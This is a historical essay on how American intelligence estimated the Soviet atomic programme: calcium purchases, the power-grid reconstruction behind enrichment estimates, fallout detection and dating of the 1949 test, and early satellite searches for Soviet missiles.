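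At 60 tons a month, the Soviet Union could make 720 tons of uranium metal a year. The analysts compared such figures with the needs of reactors like those at Hanford, the American plutonium site. They estimated that two such reactors would need about 200 tons for their first load and 500 tons a year after that. Each ton would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so 500 tons would yield 100 to 200 kilograms a year. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, so a year's output would be enough for roughly 16 to 33 bombs.

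Every step after the first depended on an assumption about Soviet plans. The calcium might have been stockpiled rather than used to make uranium, and the reactors might not have been built yet. Bitterfeld might also have been only one source of supply. The CIA concluded from a 1938 Soviet paper, found in Union Carbide's files, that the Soviet Union had no sizeable calcium industry before the war. But in March 1947 the Soviet authorities had ordered plans from Bitterfeld for new plants in the Soviet Union, and Bitterfeld did no distilling from July 1948 to August 1949. Lowenhaupt thinks this was because a Soviet distillation plant had started up. If so, the Bitterfeld figures no longer covered the programme's full supply.

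The pause also disrupted a sabotage plan. British and American intelligence intended to contaminate the calcium with boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons most strongly. The Americans had already handed over the boron, but the agent at Bitterfeld feared discovery and refused to add as much as the plan required.

A more serious difficulty was that the calcium figures disagreed with estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium orders appeared to be for two reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. The conflict remained in mid-1949, when the accumulated 680 tons of distilled calcium was enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal, whereas the ore estimate gave 850 tons as the probable figure and 1,320 as the possible one.

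The analysts gave more weight to the ore estimates and assumed a single 250-megawatt graphite reactor, or one that used heavy water. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that the ore figures came from prewar geological surveys and looked like hard science, but they were too low. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of.

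The calcium orders should probably have counted for more. Soviet planners knew their own ore supply better than foreign geologists did, and they had little reason to buy calcium for uranium they did not expect to have. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris" for the failure to consider this. In 1956 the CIA learned that the first production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts, but that others soon followed and raised the total to perhaps 700 or 800 by the middle of the decade. The calcium estimate of 500 megawatts was therefore too high at first and too low later, but it was closer to the eventual total than the single reactor the analysts had settled on. They had also seen that the Soviet plant for calcium chloride, the raw material for the metal, was designed so that its capacity could be doubled, but nobody treated this as a clue to the programme's long-term size.

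### Why uranium enrichment takes so much electricity

A bomb can also use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent uranium-235. Uranium's isotopes are almost identical chemically, so the plants of the 1940s and 1950s separated them by their slight difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, compressors force uranium hexafluoride gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter, so they move a little faster and get through slightly more often.

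The two kinds of molecule have relative weights of 349 and 352, so their average speeds differ by a factor of the square root of 352/349, or 1.0043. A single pass can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 means raising that ratio by a factor of about 1,250, which takes nearly 1,700 successive stages even with perfect barriers. Compressors run day and night to restore the gas pressure at every stage, and much of the gas goes round repeatedly. For a given design, a plant's output is proportional to the electricity its compressors use.

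Purchases helped to show that the Soviet Union was using gaseous diffusion. In 1952 and 1953 the CIA found that a Soviet procurement office in Berlin was obtaining several million square feet of very fine nickel mesh a year, and traced one shipment to a Moscow warehouse belonging to the atomic programme. The analysts could see no use for the mesh there except in diffusion barriers.

The analysts still did not know where the plant was. They suspected one of two secret sites in the northern Urals, Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh Neyvinsk, and favoured Nizhnyaya Tura because it had a large new power station. Former prisoners of war knew the right place only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk that people drank there. Debriefings of German scientists who returned from the Soviet Union in 1955 identified Kefirstadt as Verkh Neyvinsk. The power station was a poor guide to the plant's location because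 its electricity could travel to a plant a hundred miles away.

### A photograph of the Urals grid

In 1958 the CIA was trying two ways of measuring the electricity supply to these sites. In one, its economists estimated all the power generated in a region, subtracted ordinary consumption, and attributed the remainder to atomic plants. A small percentage error in these large totals can make the remainder badly wrong. A later CIA study of satellite photographs put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 megawatts. A 5 per cent error in a total of that size would change a 1,000-megawatt remainder by almost a third.

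Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled the flow of power around Boston, took the other approach and tried to reconstruct the lines running to each site. In August that year he found a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine, of the control room in Sverdlovsk that managed the Urals grid. A large diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the picture were missing. Lowenhaupt describes in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967) how he badgered a sceptical Reeves into trying to read the diagram.

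At first they did not know what area the board covered, which way was north, or whether the dots on it were switches, transformers or generators. Then Reeves recognised a long panel as the Kama hydroelectric station from a diagram of its connections in a Soviet trade journal. Other publications described two 220-kilovolt lines running from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the Chelyabinsk area. He followed these lines across the board to identify the panels at their ends. Two panels had eight and five symbols that looked like generators, matching the numbers of generators a British delegation had seen at the stations in question in 1957. North turned out to be roughly to the left.

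Reeves needed about five more months to work out the details and their implications. He used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. From another copy of the magazine picture, cropped slightly higher, he inferred a substation at Verkh Neyvinsk that the first copy had left out.

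The technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the board showed only one arriving from the north. A Soviet book on forty years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Photographs from a camera balloon recovered in Iceland then showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. The big power station that had misled the analysts therefore served the two atomic sites.

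In April 1959, Reeves calculated from the generating stations and the lines connected to them that Verkh Neyvinsk was receiving 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 per cent. This was about half of what Oak Ridge, the American enrichment site, consumed. He estimated 150 megawatts, give or take 30 per cent, for the plutonium site near Kyshtym, and up to 100 megawatts for Nizhnyaya Tura.

An American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura that July, though cloud hid Kyshtym. The pictures confirmed most of the layout Reeves had deduced, and detailed study showed that his figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was only about 10 per cent too high. This was a strong test because the photographs showed the equipment itself and were independent of the Soviet publications he had used. Nizhnyaya Tura proved to be a site for making and storing nuclear weapons, a purpose that its power consumption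 could not have revealed.

### From megawatts to enriched uranium

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, which take account of how much uranium goes in and how far the plant separates its isotopes. The calculation is then:

enriched uranium per year = electricity used per year ÷ (electricity per unit × units per kilogram)

A supply of 1,000 megawatts running all year delivers 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Later American diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235 takes about 193 of these units if the discarded uranium contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. At those rates, Verkh Neyvinsk could have made about 18,000 kilograms a year.

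Reeves's 15 per cent margin on the power turns the estimate of 18,000 kilograms into a range of 15,000 to 21,000. The plant's efficiency could matter more. If the Soviet machines needed 4,000 kilowatt-hours per unit, the output would fall to about 11,000 kilograms. This was a concern because a former prisoner's description of the barriers had led the CIA to conclude that the plant must run under considerably different conditions from American ones. Operators can also extract more uranium-235 from each ton of ore. Leaving only 0.2 per cent in the waste saves uranium but takes more electricity, and would cut the original 18,000 kilograms to about 15,000.

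A total stockpile is harder still to estimate because it depends on when each part of the plant started working. In August 1957, a U-2 photographed another diffusion plant near Tomsk, in Siberia. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt reports that it had four working buildings and a fifth under construction, and was about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge. If it used as much power for its size as Oak Ridge, it would have drawn about 330 megawatts. The photographs could not show how long each installation had been running. The CIA got much of that timetable in 1958 from a defector who had worked there as a soldier in a construction brigade.

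### Why the purchases did not give the right date

The enrichment estimates came too late to help predict the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium and exploded on 29 August 1949. The calcium evidence was available in time, but the official estimate that summer still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. Burr (2009) writes that the CIA's estimators failed to consider the intelligence on calcium, but the June 1947 report discussed it and gave more weight to the evidence on ore.

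The low ore figures explain less of the error than they seem to. A single Hanford-type reactor needed about 100 tons of uranium for its first load, which could yield 20 to 40 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least three bombs. The June 1947 report already credited the Soviet Union with 514 tons of uranium oxide. A shortage of ore would limit the eventual stockpile much more than delay the first bomb. Consistent with this, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) raised the figures for uranium reserves and for the number of bombs expected by 1955, but did not predict an earlier first bomb.

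The June 1947 report's earliest date for a Soviet bomb depended mainly on when the first small Soviet reactor had started. The report assumed that the Soviet Union had only just reached this stage and would move no faster than the Americans, who had started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the report's earliest date. But the first Soviet reactor had started in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and 31 months from then is late July 1949, about a month before the actual test.

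The Soviet Union and the United States took almost the same time to get from a first reactor to a first test. Steury nevertheless argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, because Soviet scientists had help from spies and captured Germans and knew that a bomb could work. Those are good reasons to expect a faster programme, but the larger mistake in the estimated earliest date was its starting point.

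The Bitterfeld orders contained a clue to that starting point. In November 1946 the Soviet authorities sent impurity limits based only on theoretical rates of neutron absorption, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. At the time, Lowenhaupt and his colleagues thought the new limits came from tests on a partial model about a tenth of full size. He later realised that the Soviet authorities had learned from the working reactor. Either a model or a reactor would have led to better limits, so the analysts could not tell from the change which one the Soviet Union had.

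The analysts also misjudged what kind of reactor to expect. In a note on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department said there was definite proof of a large heavy-water programme but not even a low-grade rumour of reactor-grade graphite. Reactors using only heavy water could not have produced enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But the first Soviet production reactor used graphite. The limits on impurities in the calcium were strict enough for a graphite reactor and stricter than a heavy-water reactor needed, but the analysts drew no conclusion from this, apparently because the United States used equally pure uranium in both types.

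The most likely date, mid-1953, also allowed for delays that did not happen. The United States had blocked sales of vacuum pumps and special steel that the calcium plant needed, and Steury thinks confidence in such controls probably helped push the forecast date back. Lowenhaupt could not say whether the embargo had slowed the programme at all, but it had certainly made Soviet-bloc factories learn to produce more of the equipment themselves.

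## Fallout from the first Soviet bomb, 1949

In the summer of 1949, the official forecast still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. American weather planes were carrying paper filters through the air downwind of the Soviet Union, and on 3 September one of them brought back debris from a bomb that had exploded in Kazakhstan five days earlier. The Soviet government kept its nuclear towns off the map, but the wind carried debris from the test to where American planes could collect it.

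### Fogged film and an unassigned job

The film maker Eastman Kodak was the first to detect a distant nuclear explosion from its fallout, and did so by accident. In 1945 it found fogged spots on X-ray film about two weeks after packing it in strawboard, a cheap cardboard. A mill at Vincennes, Indiana, had made the board on 6 August with water from the Wabash River. J. H. Webb, a Kodak scientist, found that the contaminant gave off no alpha particles, which ruled out natural radioactive materials. It gave off beta particles, had a half-life (the time in which half the atoms decay) of about 30 days, and behaved chemically like a rare earth. These properties matched cerium-141, a fission product. The most likely source was the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, which the United States had carried out in New Mexico on 16 July, more than 1,000 miles away.

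According to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, Webb thought the finding too sensitive to publish until 1949. The account reproduces a 1947 letter from a Los Alamos consultant asking Webb about it. Kodak fitted air samplers to its ventilation intakes to watch for more fallout.

The US government took longer to set up a watch of its own. *The Detection of Joe 1* (Northrup and Rock, 1966), published in the CIA's journal, dates the first proposal to September 1946, when the CIA's predecessor asked General Groves what instruments might detect a foreign test. Little had come of it by April 1947, and nobody was monitoring the upper atmosphere when Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, asked who was doing so. *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (*Invention & Technology*, 2006) describes how Strauss took the matter to James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, who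 replied, "Hell! We must be doing it!" Strauss pointed out that if the armed services refused the job, his commission would have to ask Congress for planes, and Congress would learn that no one had been watching. On 16 September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, but his order gave the work no money or priority. The Army Air Forces became the independent US Air Force two days later and called the programme Long Range Detection.

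### Trials in the Pacific

An explosion in Central Asia would shake the ground, make a noise and scatter debris, but nobody knew which of these the Air Force could detect from thousands of miles away. Oppenheimer thought seismic detection was a sound idea but the hunt for debris was "nonsense", because he expected a bomb exploding high in the air to leave particles too few and too small to catch. But in March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston instrument firm called Tracerlab, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles large enough to trap.

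The Air Force tried all three methods that spring during Sandstone, a series of three American bomb tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) describes the results. The largest bomb released the energy of 49 kilotons of TNT, yet seismometers more than 500 miles away did not register it. Acoustic instruments detected it at 1,700 miles, still much too short a range to cover the Soviet interior. However, planes with filters found debris over the Azores, halfway round the world. Some of it was in the form of tiny metal spheres, as Henriques had predicted.

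The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948) explains how the filters worked. Each plane exposed a pair of filter papers, and about 450 cubic feet of air flowed through each paper every minute. In three hours one paper would filter 81,000 cubic feet, roughly the air in ten small houses. After the flight a technician measured the paper with a Geiger counter shaped to wrap around it.

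Some papers came back radioactive from places that debris could not have reached. The planes had flown low over land, and the papers had probably collected radium B, a form of lead that radon gas produces as it decays. Radium B has a half-life of 27 minutes, so it and its immediate decay products almost vanish within five hours. A second count would have exposed the mistake, but the technicians had counted nearly all the papers only once. Readings from the two papers in a pair also sometimes differed by a factor of ten.

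The Air Force started an interim network in August 1948. It set the alert level for aircraft filters at 100 counts a minute, then lowered it to 50 on 1 August 1949 once it had more experience of normal readings. Certain planes always seemed to find radioactivity, until technicians realised that they were still contaminated from flying through the Eniwetok clouds.

The Defense Department's Research and Development Board doubted that the programme was worth its cost. The Air Force's request shrank from $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million. The forecasts probably weakened the case for funding, since they implied there would be nothing to detect for at least a year.

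The Naval Research Laboratory had a cheaper method. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996), recall that a radiation detector on their roof registered more when it rained. Rain washes dust out of the air, and aluminium sulphate, a chemical used in waterworks, makes the dust settle out of the water. They put up clean aluminium roofs in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, to collect rain, and asked for $80,000 to build a network. The chemists had already tested pond water from Kodiak and another Alaskan island in July 1948, found no fission products, and concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded no atomic bomb in the open air for several years. Rain collected at Kodiak between April and August 1949 also contained no fission products.

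### Alert 112

By the end of August 1949 the Air Force's network had raised 111 alerts. Each time, according to Northrup and Rock, the cause proved to be a volcanic eruption, an earthquake or an ordinary variation in background radioactivity.

On Saturday 3 September, a B-29 weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka peninsula. The paper gave 85 counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50, and the reading became Alert 112. A second paper from the same flight gave 153, which would have raised the alarm even under the earlier threshold of 100.

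Tracerlab analysed the network's filters at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, but the new ones would take three days to arrive by ordinary flights. Meanwhile, the Alaskan station kept measuring the first filter paper and sent the results to Washington, where the staff plotted how quickly its radioactivity was falling and became increasingly sure that it carried fresh fission products. They could hardly believe these came from a bomb, since a chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

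Nobody knew whether the plane had met the front or the back of a radioactive cloud, so the Air Force sent more planes to search on both sides. On Monday a plane from Guam returned with a filter reading 1,000 counts a minute. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights searched from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which gave over 1,000 counts a minute.

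Tracerlab telephoned at 3.30 a.m. on 7 September to report barium and cerium in the first samples, and rang again before nine to say it had also found molybdenum. Los Alamos analysed a separate piece of filter paper as a check.

By then the cloud had crossed the United States and was over the Atlantic. With Truman's permission, American officials told the British on 10 September that the cloud was about to pass north of Scotland. Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September, and Burr notes that the British might have missed important evidence without the warning. They sent up extra planes, whose filters collected up to about 20 times as much radioactivity as British filters had from any of the Sandstone bombs.

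The Navy's air monitor in Washington also responded on 10 September, and rain there and at Kodiak brought down more debris. The Kodiak samples gave tens of thousands of counts a minute. The Navy chemists set aside a filter paper from the Air Force that gave only a few counts a minute so they could concentrate on the rain.

### How debris dates an explosion

Fission splits uranium or plutonium into dozens of isotopes that decay at different rates. An explosion makes nearly all of them in less than a millionth of a second. The short-lived ones then disappear faster, so the ratio between two isotopes changes at a known rate.

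Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.75 days and zirconium-95 one of 64 days. Let *R* be the activity of the barium (its number of decays per minute) divided by that of the zirconium, and let *R*₀ be the same ratio just after the explosion. After *t* days:

R = R₀ × e^(−(λ_Ba − λ_Zr) × t)

Each λ is a decay constant, equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life. This gives 0.0544 per day for barium and 0.0108 for zirconium. Solving for the age of the debris gives:

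t = ln(R₀ ÷ R) ÷ (λ_Ba − λ_Zr)

The starting ratio, *R*₀, comes from laboratory measurements. Every 100 fissions of plutonium-239 yield about 5.3 atoms of barium-140 and 4.7 of zirconium-95. Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.75 days and zirconium-95 has one of 64 days, so a barium atom is about five times as likely to decay on any given day. *R*₀ is therefore (5.3 ÷ 4.7) × (64 ÷ 12.75), or about 5.7.

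Suppose a chemist separates the two elements from a filter on 12 September and finds a ratio of 3.1. The logarithm of 5.7 ÷ 3.1 is 0.61, and dividing by 0.0436 gives 14 days, so the explosion took place on 29 August. (The measurement is invented, but it is the one that debris from the actual explosion should have given that day.)

An error of 10 per cent in the ratio would move the date by about two days. Pairing barium with molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of only 66 hours, would reduce the effect of the same error to about half a day. However, only 3 per cent of the molybdenum is left after two weeks, so chemists have to measure it quickly.

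Using the wrong starting ratio is a more serious mistake. If the bomb had used uranium-235, *R*₀ would be about 4.8, and the same measurement would give an age of 10 days. The chemist therefore needs several pairs of isotopes, which will agree on the date only if the assumed bomb material is right. Debris can also lose its original proportions as it cools, because zirconium condenses early while barium-140 starts out as a gas. To reduce this problem, *Dating a nuclear event based on isotopic ratios* (2015) recommends comparing isotopes of the same element. Li (1998), in *Analysis of Fission Products*, finds that well-chosen isotopes in samples from the site can date an explosion to within a few hours. Specialists who monitor nuclear tests still use the principle. Ouedraogo (2025) applies it to two isotopes of xenon gas, whose ratio starts at about 2 and falls as the gas ages.

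The 1949 estimates varied widely in precision:

| Basis of the estimate | Date of the explosion |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos analysis of filter samples | Probably within the previous month |
| Navy analysis of fallout | Probably no earlier than 24 August |
| Weather Bureau tracing of winds | 27 to 29 August |
| Tracerlab analysis of filter samples | Midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August |
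| Actual time | 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 29 August |

Tracerlab's estimate, as reported in Invention & Technology, was only an hour off. The Air Force nevertheless chose 27 August as the probable date and, according to Gordin, kept it until the mid-1950s. It had combined the chemistry with a reconstruction of the cloud's path, but had no reliable wind measurements for the first few days. The meteorologists instead used theoretical winds calculated from air pressure, which could be wrong by 25 per cent. Over the roughly 5,000 kilometres from the test site to Kamchatka, that is an error of more than 1,000 kilometres. If Tracerlab did report 29 August, adding the reconstruction made the official date less accurate.

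### Telling a bomb from a reactor

Barium, zirconium and molybdenum form in nuclear reactors as well as in bombs, but their ages could prove that a bomb had exploded. A bomb creates all its fission products at once, so every pair of isotopes gives the same date. A reactor makes them continuously for months. The short-lived isotopes decay almost as fast as they form while the long-lived ones accumulate, so different pairs give different dates.

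If a reactor leaked after running steadily for six months, a chemist who analysed the debris immediately and assumed it came from a bomb would date the explosion to about 8 days earlier using molybdenum and barium, but about 34 days earlier using barium and zirconium. No single explosion could produce both results, so Tracerlab calculated a "radioactive birthday" for each isotope and treated the debris as a bomb's only if the birthdays matched.

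Chemists can distinguish plutonium fission from uranium fission by the proportions of the fission products. Plutonium-239 yields about ten times as much ruthenium-106 per fission as uranium-235, for example, while the yields of barium-140 differ by less than a fifth. A chemist can therefore use barium to measure how much fission took place and ruthenium to identify whether plutonium or uranium split.

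The debris also contained neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. Tracerlab had never calibrated its instruments for neptunium, so Los Alamos irradiated a sample over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on the Monday. The measurements showed that the Soviet bomb contained a large amount of ordinary uranium. Together with the signs of plutonium fission, this pointed to a plutonium core inside a heavy uranium shell, called a tamper, the same arrangement as in the Nagasaki bomb. The tamper holds the core together a little longer as it explodes.

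Navy chemists also extracted what appeared to be plutonium from the Kodiak rain. It gave only about 10 alpha counts a minute, but the alpha particles left tracks of the right length in photographic emulsion. Finding plutonium was not enough to show that a plutonium bomb had exploded, because reactors also contain it and even a uranium bomb leaves some behind through the decay of neptunium-239. A chemist at the University of California later measured the proportions of the different plutonium isotopes in the Kodiak sample, which indicated an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

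Invention & Technology goes further and says that the bomb's resemblance to the Nagasaki weapon showed massive Soviet espionage. The Soviet Union had copied the American design, but debris could hardly have proved it, because competent designers working independently might also have put plutonium inside uranium. Firmer evidence came a few months later with the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to Moscow.

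### Why 85 counts proved little

All 111 earlier alerts had been false alarms, but the next could still be real, since a first test had to come some day. A standard correction for such a run adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes the odds that the next alert is real 1 to 112. An analyst who believed the official forecast would have put the odds lower still.

With prior odds of 1 to 112 in favour of a bomb, the analyst would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 112 to reach even odds, and about 11,000 to be 99 per cent sure. A reading of 85 counts a minute was far weaker evidence than that. It was only 35 above a threshold that natural radioactivity had often crossed, and a filter that had passed through only the edge of a bomb's cloud could give the same reading as one full of radon decay products.

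The later tests were much stronger because each removed a whole class of innocent explanations:

| Evidence | What it ruled out |
|---|---|
| Counts of 85 and 153 on the first filters | Very little |
| Slow decline of the first filter's activity | Short-lived products of radon |
| Barium, cerium and molybdenum | Volcanoes and other natural sources |
| Similar debris in Navy and British samples | Contamination of one plane or laboratory |
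| The same date from several isotopes | A leak from a reactor or waste from a bomb plant |

The slow decline mattered because natural radioactivity on a filter mostly disappears within a day, whereas five-day-old bomb debris loses only about a fifth of its activity in the next 24 hours. Molybdenum-99 was stronger evidence. Any that existed when the Earth formed decayed long ago, and natural processes make far too little to show up on a filter, so detecting it was vastly more likely if the source was recent man-made fission than if it was a volcano.

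Two days after Tracerlab's finding, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, was still cautious. His *Report of Surveillance* (Hillenkoetter, 1949) gave Truman four possible explanations for the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb plant. He noted that a volcano in the northern Japanese islands had been active on 2 September. A volcano would have explained the counts well, but not the molybdenum. Hanford gases also fitted poorly, because zirconium does not readily become a gas and drift across an ocean. An accident at a Soviet plant was the most serious alternative, and the matching dates were the best evidence against it.

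The 500 radioactive samples all came from one cloud, so they were not 500 independent pieces of evidence. The extra filters made it very unlikely that a contaminated plane had caused the alarm, but no number of them could show whether the debris came from a bomb or a reactor. The Navy's rainwater samples were a more useful check because they involved different equipment and chemists. Rain sampling had already helped in mid-August, when the Air Force issued a false alert about a possible test and the Navy found no debris.

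### The review and the announcement

The Air Force asked Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, to chair a review panel that included Oppenheimer. The panel heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British, who all agreed that there had been a nuclear explosion. Its report of 20 September supported the conclusion that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb.

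While the experts were examining the evidence, another committee, appointed that spring, nearly shut the programme down. It recommended cutting the budget to $1.7 million less than the Air Force had already committed, and by 16 September the Research and Development Board had approved the cut and ordered a halt to further spending. The Air Force had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

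Truman waited a few days before telling the public. According to notes by his aide George Elsey, filed with *Statement by the President* (1949), he wanted to be sure, and he feared that the news would be too much of a shock on top of Britain's devaluation of the pound, due on 18 September. On 23 September officials were discussing a further delay for more chemical analysis when the president's assistant Stephen Early learned by telephone that a rumour of the test was about to appear on the news wires. Early said that the announcement must go out immediately. Truman then announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union in the past few weeks.

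The American announcement of the test gave no date and did not explain how the Americans knew. According to Burr, the Soviet leaders were probably stunned, because they had hoped to keep the test secret and had not known that the United States had a detection system. They later learned how the system worked from spies at the British embassy in Washington.

### A finished bomb, years ahead of the forecast

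The fallout showed that the Soviet Union had a bomb and that it worked, which almost completely answered two of the four questions, existence and stage. It also partly answered the question of capability. The debris revealed the bomb's materials, and the quantity of debris, combined with the weather, gave a rough yield of 20 kilotons. A later review of acoustic records found weak signals at two stations, which gave better estimates of the time, place and yield.

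Similar analysis revealed more about later weapons. After a 400-kiloton Soviet test in August 1953, American physicists worked out from the debris that the bomb had alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, a hydrogen fuel. They also concluded that it lacked the separate second stage that gave American hydrogen bombs their much greater power.

Debris from one explosion revealed almost nothing about the size of the programme. The estimates of calcium and electricity were more useful for that. The Air Force tried to estimate the military threat in October 1949, but Burr judges that the result had little to do with the real situation. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951.

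The method also needed an explosion in the open air. American filters could catch debris from China's first test in 1964, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that moved their own tests underground. Invention & Technology suggests that the Soviet Union did not mind giving up tests in the atmosphere, because the debris had revealed too many of its secrets.

Above all, fallout gave no advance warning. Steury traces how the American forecast that it overturned had grown less accurate over time. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 the analysts doubted that it could come before 1953, and from July 1948 they called mid-1953 the most probable date. British intelligence did somewhat better, forecasting January 1951, but it too relied on the supposed shortage of uranium.

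Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. That was true of the earliest date the analysts thought possible, mid-1950, but the date they thought most probable was almost four years too late. They had repeated the later date on 24 August, five days before the explosion. The CIA repeated it on 20 September, the day the Bush panel reported that the bomb had already gone off.

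## Satellite photographs of Soviet missiles and the Chinese test site

Fallout could reveal a weapon only after its owner had tested it. From 1960, American satellites photographed large parts of the Soviet Union and China, so analysts could also look for weapons that nobody had fired. In 1961, the photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than American intelligence had forecast. In 1964, they showed a nuclear test site nearing completion in China, but analysts wrongly concluded that China would not have the material for a bomb until the following year.

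### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed in October. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead, and called its supposed lead the missile gap.

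American agencies had good evidence that the missile existed and could fly. They followed its test flights from Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and a U-2 photographed the launch site two days after the Soviet announcement. They knew much less about how many missiles were ready elsewhere. In an annex to its June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that it based its figures for Soviet bombers mainly on good information about production and units, but relied much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking for its missile figures.

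The agencies issued a joint forecast in February 1960. Its low figures assumed that one factory was making ICBMs, and its high figures assumed two. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint a CIA history that compares the forecast with the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
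| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The agencies revised the forecast later in 1960 but still disagreed widely. The Army and Navy expected 50 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Bird and Bird point out that each service knew its estimates of Soviet weapons would affect its share of the defence budget.

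The analysts' main mistake was to treat continued testing as a sign of large-scale deployment. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and needed massive infrastructure. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few launch sites for it and wait for a smaller missile. Test flights were likely whether they planned to deploy many SS-6s or only a few, so the flights were weak evidence of which plan they had chosen.

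Some evidence cast doubt on estimates of a large Soviet missile force. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such an effort. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and rated four others as possible. But U-2s had not photographed large areas of the country, and the Air Force argued that the missing missiles were there.

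### Film from orbit

President Eisenhower approved Corona, a secret programme of photographic satellites, in February 1958. Thirteen attempts failed before one fully succeeded in August 1960. Each satellite's camera exposed a long strip of film, which wound into a capsule. The capsule then separated, fired a small rocket to slow down, and descended by parachute over the Pacific, where an aircraft trailing hooks tried to catch it in the air. Analysts therefore received pictures in batches, days after the camera took them.

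A U-2 could take sharper pictures, but only along its route, and the Soviet Union had shot one down in May 1960. Because the Earth turned beneath it, a satellite passing near the poles covered a different strip of country on each orbit. The first successful satellite flight covered more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country and more than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

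Corona's early pictures had a resolution of about 40 feet, and later cameras improved this to 6 feet. At 40 feet, an analyst could see roads, clearings and large buildings, but not the equipment on a launch pad. That was enough for a first search. Schultz's *U.S. National Security and the Geopolitical Setting, 1957–1960* describes how officials planning Corona's successors in July 1960 put finding ICBM sites first and photographing them in more detail second.

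### Recognising a launch complex

In June 1961 a satellite photographed a forest near Yur'ya, about 500 miles north-east of Moscow, and gave analysts their first view of an ICBM base away from the test range at Tyuratam. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *ICBM Launch Complex, Yur'ya, USSR* (1961) explains how they recognised it. They already had an example to compare it with, Launch Complex C at Tyuratam, which American analysts had described in July 1960, before any satellite had returned film.

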